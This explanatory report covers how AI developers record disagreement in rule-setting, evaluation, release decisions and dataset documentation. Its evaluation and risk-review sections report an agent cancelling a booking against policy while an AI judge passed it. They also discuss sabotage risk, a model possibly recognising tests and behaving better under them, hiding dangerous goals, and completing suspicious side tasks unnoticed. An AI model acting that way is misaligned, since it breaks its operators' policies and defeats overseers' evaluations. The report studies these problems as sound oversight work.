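The 80% figure is a rough guide to public support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the text leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a few people did most of the disagreeing.

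OpenAI tried two ways of turning the differences into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

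OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants could not see from single conversations. OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible.

*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, reports that one adopted change reworded the guidance on political content. LLMBase, a website that tracks AI news, lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt, one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and one to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI's concern about political content was mass persuasion. Participants who judge one answer at a time have no reason to consider the combined effect of a million of them. OpenAI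 also notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance. These reasons are specific enough for people outside the company to examine and dispute.

The exercise is less informative about disagreements between participants, because OpenAI focused on the preferences they shared and left the disagreements for future research. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

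OpenAI released the participants' input as a public dataset, but individual responses are hard to trace to specific sentences in the Model Spec. In the 12 September 2025 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits the consultation with "several other improvements" to two sections but does not list those improvements.

### Keeping criteria that conflict

Hitzig and colleagues returned to the same participants' responses to find out why people preferred one answer to another. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and they could add their own. After removing unusable material, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

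Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of their criteria. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks the chatbot to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another asks for relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt and includes neither of these. For the manager who doesn't want to hire women, the core version leaves out the criteria asking for a moral objection and a neutral tone, but keeps others, such as warning about legal risks and challenging the stereotype. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

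Calculating a score from even the full version can hide a dispute. A criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score, just as if all 16 had rated it 0.

The researchers tested both versions on new answers to 140 prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Scores from the full version put pairs of answers in the same order as the participants' combined ranking 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the core version. Removing the conflicts does not seem to have lowered agreement with the combined ranking, but the researchers had produced the new answers by revising the crowd's favourite, so the answers may have differed little on the disputed points. On the original answers, which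 a model had written to represent different viewpoints, the full version did slightly better (61% against 58%). Both tests also used the participants' combined ranking as the standard, which makes a minority's preferences hard to detect.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) preserves disagreement over chatbot replies without trying to settle it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked them what they wanted from a chatbot, and had them talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants could choose the topic, but were asked to hold some conversations about their values or about controversial subjects. Some people scored the same reply inconsistently. The published data link each person's ratings to their survey answers through a coded ID.

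Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models in the PRISM dataset depended on who was in the sample. A developer can use the data to see how a choice of participants would affect the result. But nobody used PRISM to write a rule, so there are no adopted or rejected proposals to examine. A developer who relies on PRISM's record of what people wanted still has to document what it decided.

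### How companies record revisions and objections

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises its rules. Dozens of people have written parts of the Spec, any employee can comment or propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them", and tries to point out where two rules conflict. For example, a rule to be warm could lead a chatbot to tell a white lie, which would break a rule against lying. The Spec asks for politeness without lies that would amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

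OpenAI reports that staff often reached real consensus once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely. This suggests that vague wording causes some disputes over rules, as it does in annotation. But agreement within one company is weak evidence that users or critics would accept the same rule.

OpenAI documents changes to its Model Spec fairly well. It publishes the source text and an archive of released versions, starting with the second, from February 2025. It also summarises revisions in release notes. The August 2026 revisions include clearer guidance on how a chatbot should relate to teenagers and on what it should do when a user's question rests on a false premise.

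OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a larger revision that reorganised the text around five values, including honesty and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) used a comparison he had commissioned of the old and new versions, and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism was that many new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. If he is right, those examples don't meet OpenAI's aim of using them to reveal hard conflicts.

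A reader who compares versions can find out what changed and when, but not which alternatives staff considered, who objected or why an objection failed. The reader also can't distinguish a rule that staff argued over intensely from one that nobody questioned.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a text that explains the thinking behind its guidance, which the company uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for the model and says all other guidance should be consistent with it. Giving reasons makes a rule easier to challenge, because critics can argue that a reason is mistaken or doesn't support the rule. But these reasons come from the side that prevailed, and readers also need to know what the other side argued.

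Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models, with contributing to Claude's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company wrote that it had sought feedback from Claude models, wanted to know where Claude disagreed and might change its decisions as a result. It also wrote that it did not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution was right, because training on the document had shaped that endorsement. That caution is justified. A model's objection may be more informative than its approval, since training pushes towards approval, but the objection could also come from some other part of the training data. To let others judge this feedback, a developer would have to publish the model version, the questions, the answers and what staff changed in response.

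### One rule and many views

Fazelpour and Fleisher object to methods that look for agreement across groups, including the one behind the public constitution. They accept that such methods try to avoid a tyranny of the majority, but argue that the methods still dissolve disagreement because people with opposing views get no real opportunity to discuss them. They see this as a form of perspectival homogenization.

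The exercises described here are open to this criticism. On Polis, people can vote on each other's statements but can't reply to them. Hitzig and colleagues did not show a participant's written criteria to anyone else. Suppose a social worker proposes that a chatbot should never suggest confronting a violent partner, because she has seen what can follow. Others may vote against her statement as too restrictive without hearing her reason. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking people to justify their judgements and showing them opposing arguments. They point to STELA, which used structured discussion with communities to work out rules for AI systems.

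The strongest reply is that a chatbot has to respond in some way when a user asks for a political opinion, so its developer needs a rule that staff can apply and test. OpenAI argues that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, and force the company to make any change explicit. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no specific wording to dispute, and the model's behavior would in effect set the limits.

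This reply justifies having one public rule, but not leaving the losing arguments out of the record, since a developer can publish both. One rule can also allow different behaviour for different users. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. For instance, a model shouldn't insult the user by default, but it can when the user asks for a comic roast. In the two-group example, the chatbot could stay out of political arguments by default and argue for a position when a user asks. Most of the larger group could then get what they want without changing what the smaller group sees.

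Defaults work less well when one user's choice affects other people. Letting each user decide can't settle a dispute over bomb-making instructions, and it may not settle one over mass-produced political persuasion. People can also disagree about which rules should be defaults. A developer therefore has to make some decisions that part of the public rejects, and these are the most important ones to document.

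### What a decision record should contain

A stakeholder decision record sets out a disputed question, the positions people took and how the developer resolved it. The record for the political question in the two-group example might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and scope | Should the chatbot give its own opinion on political questions when a user asks? Applies to the consumer product |
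| Options | (a) Give an opinion. (b) Never give one. (c) Give none by default, but argue for any side on request |
| Who held each | (a) 57 of the group of 60 and 4 of the group of 40. (b) 3 and 36. (c) Proposed by policy staff after the vote |
| Decision | Option (c) |
| Author | Head of model policy, after review by the safety and legal teams |
| Reason | Lets users hear arguments they ask for without the chatbot volunteering a political view to people who object |
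| Main remaining objection | Some of the group of 60 regard a chatbot that hides its leanings as less honest than one that states them |
| Date for review | In six months, or earlier if tests show that the chatbot argues better for one side |

The list of options should include those the developer rejected, because the final rule won't show them. The entry on who held each option should give numbers for each group as well as a total, and distinguish participants' proposals from those of staff. In the example, nobody outside the company voted on option (c), so the developer can't present it as the public's choice.

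Naming who made a decision, rather than attributing it to "internal review", makes someone answerable for it. The developer's stated reason should address the main objection and make clear whether the developer rejected an option on principle or because it wasn't feasible. A rejection based on feasibility should lapse when the obstacle disappears. For example, if OpenAI could reliably verify users' ages, an argument against erotica based on the difficulty of age verification would no longer hold. Without a review date, people can't easily tell a deferred proposal from a rejected one.

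By this standard, OpenAI documented participants' views well in its 2025 consultation, publishing them in a dataset, and gave usable reasons for some refusals. It was less clear about who made the decisions, which it attributed to a review process, and it deferred some changes to "upcoming work".

Fazelpour and Fleisher add that developers should document decisions from different stages together and check that they are compatible with one another. Each record should therefore link to the recruitment criteria, the exact wording people voted on and the method used to form groups.

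If a company publishes the full record of a disagreement, employees may hold back objections because their names will appear next to them, and a detailed argument about a safety rule could help someone evade it. The company can publish roles instead of names and mark the passages it has withheld. Outsiders then have to trust that a complete version exists and that nobody has changed it since. Tamper-evident storage can help establish both.

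## Disagreement among evaluators and reviewers before release

After choosing a model's rules, a developer has to find out whether the model follows them and is safe enough to release. Evaluators can disagree about individual outputs, and reviewers about what the test results imply for risk.

### Four scoring methods for the same conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four automated methods for scoring customer service agents with the judgement of two people. The agents took part in 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking. A policy document sets out what the agent may do.

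The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer written in advance. Companies have no such answer for conversations with live customers, so they may ask an AI judge to read the transcript and pass or fail it. Im used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, as a judge both with and without the policy document. The fourth method is a simple rule, applied without an AI model, that checks whether the task called for a database change and whether one happened.

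In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to cancel a reservation. The policy did not allow the cancellation, but the agent made it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The AI judge passed the conversation, while the benchmark's scoring failed it. Across all conversations, the two methods agreed only 56.2% of the time. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when it evaluated the same conversation twice, so running it again would not have revealed the disagreement.

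To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations. They did not see the automated verdicts, the benchmark's correct answers or the name of the model behind the agent. For each conversation they answered three yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.32 |
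| Did it comply with the policy? (second round) | 74.2% | 0.31 |
| Did it change data when it should, and only then? | 75.0% | 0.48 |

After the first round on policy compliance, the annotators met, following a procedure they had fixed in advance. They decided to judge only the situation at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected its mistake would count as compliant. They then relabelled all 120 conversations separately. Agreement rose by nine percentage points, but kappa fell slightly because both annotators now answered "yes" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Because of the new rule, the final labels no longer show how often agents broke the policy along the way.

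The annotators still disagreed about 80 of the 360 labels, in 62 conversations. They settled all 80 in a second meeting, wrote down a reason for each decision and kept the original labels. At this meeting they also added a rule for customers who confirm a request and then leave before the agent carries it out. The rule affected seven conversations. Im published the labels, rules and reasons, so others can check each decision.

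Im also repeated the comparison using only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently. The main results held, but the ranking of methods on policy compliance changed. The procedure is weak because no third person judged the disputes. One annotator had designed the study and the other worked for the same company, so outsiders might have settled some of the 62 conversations differently.

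The final human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the benchmark's scoring in an estimated 82% of all conversations and the verdicts of the AI judge without the policy in 58%. When the judge was wrong, it was almost always too lenient. In 11 of the 120 labelled conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy prohibited. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document, while the simple rule caught all of them.

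GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, passed six of the 11. When it also received the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent depending on whether the judge receives the policy document.

On policy compliance, the four methods in the main comparison matched the human labels 60% to 67% of the time. Marking every conversation as compliant would have matched them 69% of the time. The annotators themselves often disagreed on this question, so the low scores may be due to an unclear question as well as poor judges.

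### Expert agreement as a yardstick

How closely an AI judge should agree with experts depends on how often the experts agree with each other. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports reviewer agreement for CAVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents damage correct work when someone falsely blames them for a fault. Two reviewers independently decided whether each of the 365 tasks was good enough to include. They agreed on 340 (93.2%), with a kappa of 0.64. If both rejected tasks at about the same rate, these figures imply that each rejected roughly one task in ten, and that they agreed on only about half of the tasks that at least one of them rejected.

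An AI judge then scored the agents' behaviour. It matched expert labels in 85.0% of audited runs on whether the agent accepted the blame, and in 88.3% on whether the agent took account of the evidence. To interpret these figures, a reader would need to know how often experts agree with each other on the same two questions. The reviewers' 93.2% can't serve as that comparison because it concerns a different decision.

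*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but with only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

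To estimate the human figure, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference served as the correct answer. They picked one such score at random for each proposal, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score, leaving out ties. A more direct measure, which used only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

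The 77% also depends on which comparisons the benchmark includes. Before discussion, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all comparisons afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The benchmark keeps only these confident preferences, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points.

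This filter makes sense for a test that needs correct answers. Some of the disagreements it removes came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work. A model that scored 77% would therefore match researchers on the clearest choices, but its developer would still know little about how it handles proposals that experts disagree about.

### When several ratings are defensible

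Agreement with a majority label is a poor test of an AI judge when more than one rating is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a single rater would accept several answers. Most rating tasks still make raters choose one, and people and AI judges may differ in how they choose.

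Suppose ten people rate a comment. Two think only "toxic" is right, three think only "not toxic" is right and five would accept either. When they have to choose, all five pick "not toxic", which produces a majority of eight to two. Two AI judges rate the same comment many times:

| | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" | Usual answer if only one is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 70% | 80% | Not toxic |
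| Judge A | 10% | 100% | Not toxic |
| Judge B | 80% | 60% | Toxic |

The standard test counts judge A as right and judge B as wrong, even though judge B is much closer to people's views about which answers are acceptable. The squared differences in the first two columns add up to an error of 0.40 for judge A and 0.05 for judge B. A platform that wants to hide any comment most people could reasonably call toxic should choose judge B.

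The forced answers can't show this, because ten people with firm views could also split eight to two. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the acceptable answers can't be recovered from forced ones unless raters are told what to do when several answers fit.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard tests could select an AI judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version with eight models, the standard test ranked the best judge of toxicity seventh. However, the human raters had to choose one answer, so the researchers had to assume how often raters would have accepted another. The researchers based their range of assumptions on the behaviour of AI judges. The experiments therefore do not establish how often standard tests select a worse judge.

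The first recommendation is to remove the indeterminacy where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. Otherwise, developers should ask raters to mark every acceptable answer, then report how closely the judge matches the share of raters who accept each one. A developer that already has forced answers can collect both forced answers and all acceptable answers for a small sample. In the experiments, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as complete data. If that is impossible, the developer should compare the judge with the full spread of human answers, using a measure such as KL divergence, instead of with the majority's answer.

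Measures of agreement can hide errors on rare but serious cases. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had an AI judge grade 54 model outputs on several questions, including whether they posed a safety risk. The judge's agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1% depending on the question, but it matched none of the labels on outputs that Reynolds marked as risky. This was a small pilot with one human labeller. But developers should still report results on serious cases separately, as with rare labels from human annotators, and include the score the judge would get by always giving the most common answer.

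Reynolds also recommends separate labels for task success, policy compliance and safety risk instead of a single pass or fail. If evaluators disagree on one label, the developer knows which part of the test to inspect.

### Who makes the release decision

Developers use test results to help decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, which a board committee can review. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer and called for feedback from internal and external experts.

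Both frameworks give staff a way to report suspected breaches, and in its framework OpenAI also commits to documenting the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Neither arrangement guarantees that dissent will be recorded. An adviser who thinks a risk is too high is not reporting a breach, and an account of the group's reasoning can omit the objections of a member who disagreed with the decision.

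In 2026 Anthropic added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and committed to working towards public reviews of them by outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of that report but had not done so.

### Outside objections to a risk report

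The clearest published disagreements about risk come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR first published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The following year, it reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6.

In the 2026 reviews, METR rated each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement with the claim. It could therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR also graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. It raised no critical objections, which would have meant that it significantly disagreed with the report's main conclusion.

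METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it asked whether the model could recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better then.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that the model could automate scientific research, including AI research. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Reporting only that "an outside reviewer agreed" would leave out that METR had different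 reasons for agreeing.

The table gives five of the disputes and their outcomes.

| Anthropic's position | METR's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No participant in a staff survey thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automating AI research | One of the 16 never directly answered the question | METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report |
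| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research, so the risk is low | AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction | METR maintained the objection |
| Training gives the model no significant incentive to develop dangerous goals | The report gave too little information about the incentives in its training tasks | METR reduced the objection from significant to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results |
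| Opus 4.6 refuses to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models | The report did not explain the cause of the change | METR withdrew the objection after a private explanation |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests | The model may recognise artificial tests, and the tests had missed some milder misbehaviour | METR remained uncertain about the claim |

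METR wrote two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one that accounted for later changes. Readers can compare them to see which objections led to revisions. For the sabotage report, METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match a version it had shared on 3 March 2026. For the research report, METR expected changes that would correct how Anthropic described its evidence without altering its conclusion about risk.

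Readers can't assess the objections that METR withdrew after private correspondence, because Anthropic's report omits the information that persuaded METR. Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

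Anthropic could also redact sensitive information from METR's review of the research report, or veto the review's publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. It made no redactions and allowed the review to appear. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

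### Dissent among staff

The survey in the first row of the table shows how a summary can omit internal disagreement. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five did not choose the lowest option, "unlikely" (a probability below 50%). Anthropic contacted these five by direct message and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

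Anthropic mentioned the five in the model's system card and said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the probability below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

Even this corrected result gives little information about whether the risk is very low, because someone who estimated a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who estimated 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

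Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can also bias a survey. If some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. A fairer procedure would ask all 16 to reconsider and publish both sets of answers, much as Im kept the labels from before the final meeting.

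The survey measured opinion about one model on a question the company chose. Mills reported in Axios in November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely, but did not give a count.

Several official and outside assessments cover periods too early to confirm or refute an account of what staff believed in November. Anthropic's August risk report covers events up to 15 July, according to Mowshowitz. METR's reviews of the two earlier reports focus on Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer in subject because it assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the assessment ended on 16 March.

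### Reasons for keeping dissent confidential

The concern that staff will hold back objections they expect to be published also applies to release decisions. But the pressure METR worried about came from inside the company, where an employer knew who had given an unwelcome answer, and keeping answers from the public doesn't reduce that pressure. An anonymous survey run by an outside organisation would protect staff from exposure to both the public and their employer, and the company could publish the totals if the groups were large enough that nobody could identify individuals.

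Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality, but the experience with the Opus 4.6 sabotage report is encouraging. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety, but let METR read them. METR concluded that publishing them would harm Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, although it thought some information from one passage could be released with little harm. It also reported that the withheld passages had little influence on its conclusions.

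An outside reviewer can therefore vouch for what a company leaves out without revealing it, but only if the reviewer examines everything relevant. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it shared in private correspondence.

Companies may also prefer to discuss warnings without writing them down because they fear liability. If a model causes harm, a written warning that managers overruled could become evidence against them. However, a record made at the time could show that managers took the warning seriously and had good reasons to reject it. Without one, the company can only reconstruct its reasons after learning how the release turned out.

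Keeping warnings private also makes them hard to evaluate. The public learned of expert testers' doubts about the 2025 GPT-4o update because the launch failed and OpenAI explained why. Testers may have had similar doubts about launches that went well. Outsiders can't judge how reliable such warnings are if they hear only about the ones that proved right. A company worried about immediate legal or commercial harm could give every objection to an outside reviewer before launch and publish a summary after a fixed period, however the launch went.

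## What datasheets, model cards and regulations ask for

Developers usually document a dataset or model by filling in a template, and whether they mention disagreement depends largely on its questions. Some templates include a direct question about disagreement, but a developer can complete others without mentioning that annotators disagreed.

### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known template for documenting datasets. It borrows the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component. Its questions include why a team created the dataset, whether each item has a label, who collected the data and what they earned, whether anyone cleaned or labelled the data, and who will maintain the dataset. None of the questions covers how many people labelled each item or whether they agreed.

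Some questions in the template come close to asking about annotator disagreement. One asks whether the developer saved the "raw" data, but the template's examples of raw data are unprocessed text and images, so a company that kept the comments and deleted its annotators' answers could reply "yes". Another asks about errors and sources of noise. A developer could report split votes there, but only by classing them as noise. Gebru and colleagues did not intend their list of questions to be complete and expect developers in each field to add to it.

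Model cards cover a model's performance, intended use and limitations (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025, *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*). The original template, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2019, has sections for which datasets the developer tested the model on, why they chose them and how they prepared them. It too has no section for whether annotators disagreed about the labels that serve as correct answers.

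That omission affects how readers interpret a model's score. Suppose the two annotators who call the three disputed comments toxic are always D and E, and a model gives the same ten answers as they do. Its card would report 70% accuracy, because the majority label counts as correct. A reader could not tell that two of the five annotators agreed with the model on every comment. System cards have no common template, so each developer decides whether to mention disagreement among testers or reviewers.

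### Templates that ask about annotators

Data statements are a template for documenting language datasets. McMillan-Major and Bender set out the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024). This version has a section on annotators that asks for their number, age, gender, ethnicity, first language and relevant training. The section also covers the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, which is valuable because they settle many disputes before labelling begins. If software produced the labels, the template asks the developer to describe the people behind the software's training data as far as possible.

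The annotator section has no question about how often annotators disagreed. McMillan-Major and Bender advise developers to report annotator demographics for the whole dataset instead of for each individual. This protects annotators' privacy but prevents readers from checking whether dissenting annotators had something in common.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) goes further, with a template whose annotation section asks for the number of annotators per item, the distribution of labels and the policy for adjudicating between annotators. The section also suggests measures of quality, including inter-rater reliability (another name for inter-annotator agreement). Developers can report these measures for the whole dataset or for each annotator. Pushkarna and colleagues developed the template while helping 12 teams at a large technology company document 22 datasets.

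A completed Data Card could therefore show that D and E matched the majority on only 70% of comments. But the template lets developers choose the measure, so they could report a single kappa instead. The template also includes no question about why annotators disagreed.

### The four CrowdWorkSheets questions

The most direct questions come from Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a template for datasets labelled by crowdworkers. It builds on the earlier advice of Denton and colleagues and turns several of their recommendations into questions for the developer. Four of them concern the step from individual answers to a finished dataset:

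- **Quality:** "How do you define the annotation quality in your context", and what did you do to check it?
- **Patterns:** "Have you conducted any analysis on disagreement patterns?" If so, what did you do and find?
- **Sources:** "Did you analyze potential sources of disagreement?"
- **Released labels:** "How do the individual annotator responses relate to the final labels" in the dataset?

Together, these questions cover much of what a single agreement score doesn't show, but a developer can answer "no" to the questions about patterns and sources and still complete the form.

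Díaz and colleagues fill in the template for an imaginary project in which crowdworkers rate the toxicity of 20,000 tweets. The developers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. They attribute the low agreement to many demographic groups agreeing strongly among themselves but differing from the majority, rather than to poor data. They admit that they did not check whether disagreement varied with a tweet's topic or with how quickly people answered. They release every answer and let users decide how to combine them.

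Other parts of the form help readers interpret the kappa. The developers recruited people with experience of online harassment and screened out anyone who did not label certain tweets as toxic. They also included five quality checks in each batch of 40 tweets and discarded batches that failed at least two, which removed 12% of the data. The kappa describes only the annotators and answers that remained, and these filters may have removed some sincere disagreement along with careless work.

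### Disagreement in a machine-readable format

Datasheets and similar documents are mostly prose, which makes it hard to search thousands of them. The Croissant format instead stores information about a dataset in named fields that software can read. The *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, adds fields for responsible AI, including the number of human labels per item, the annotators' demographics and any software used for labelling.

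The "rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis" field covers disagreement on individual items, systematic disagreement between demographic groups and the relation between individual answers and final labels. These topics closely follow those in CrowdWorkSheets. The field holds free text, so software can check that a developer filled it in but can't easily check whether the text covers these topics.

In the specification's example entry for DICES-350, the 350-conversation part of the DICES chatbot dataset, this field covers the removal of careless annotators and the combined safety ratings. It omits how often the remaining annotators disagreed and whether groups differed, although studying such differences was a main purpose of the dataset.

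MLCommons updated the Croissant format to version 1.1 in January 2026 (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have Croissant metadata, according to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, but that figure does not show how many include the responsible-AI fields. Researchers preparing a dataset for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, can use the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* to find and fill in missing responsible-AI fields.

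### One record, filled in twice

A typical thin entry for the ten-comment example would be:

> Labels by majority vote, kappa 0.64.

If the developer looked at who disagreed and asked them why, it could write a fuller record. The table gives an invented example and names one template that would prompt for each entry.

| Entry | Full record | A template that asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Mark a comment as toxic if it is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The guidelines did not change during labelling | CrowdWorkSheets |
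| Annotators | Five people, coded A to E. Each labelled all ten comments alone in March 2026. The developer removed nobody | Data statements |
| Answers | Four comments unanimously toxic and three unanimously not toxic. Comments 8, 9 and 10 each had two votes for "toxic" and three for "not toxic" | Data Cards |
| Agreement | 70% of comments unanimous; 82% agreement averaged over pairs; Fleiss' kappa 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 1 | Data Cards |
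| Pattern | D and E cast the "toxic" votes on all three split comments | CrowdWorkSheets |
| Source | The three comments use a nickname that D and E knew as an insult to a local minority. A, B and C had never seen it | CrowdWorkSheets |
| Final labels | Majority vote, so comments 8, 9 and 10 are "not toxic". The dataset also includes every individual answer under the annotators' codes | Croissant |
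| Known errors | The majority label is probably wrong for these three comments. The next version of the guidelines will explain the nickname | Datasheets |

The thin entry doesn't show that the same pair dissented each time. It also omits the disputed comments, the number of annotators and the type of kappa. Someone building a toxicity filter could not tell from it that a model trained on the dataset would learn to accept a particular insult.

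With the full record, that person could correct three labels before training. Someone who disagreed with the developer's explanation could examine the individual answers and propose a different explanation. The record also shows that ten comments are too few to measure agreement precisely. The confidence interval, calculated by leaving out each comment in turn and recomputing kappa, runs from weak to perfect agreement.

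Most of these entries come straight from the saved answers, but to explain the split, someone had to ask D and E, and preferably A, B and C too, about the three comments while they still remembered them.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its most detailed documentation duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to manage their data properly. This covers annotation, labelling and aggregation, among other operations. The article does not define "aggregation", which may mean merging data rather than combining annotators' votes.

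Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation that providers prepare for regulators must contain. Where relevant, the documentation must describe where the data came from, how the provider selected them and what labelling procedures it used. The Act does not expressly require a record of disagreement. A provider could describe its procedure as five annotators and a majority vote without recording any of the split votes.

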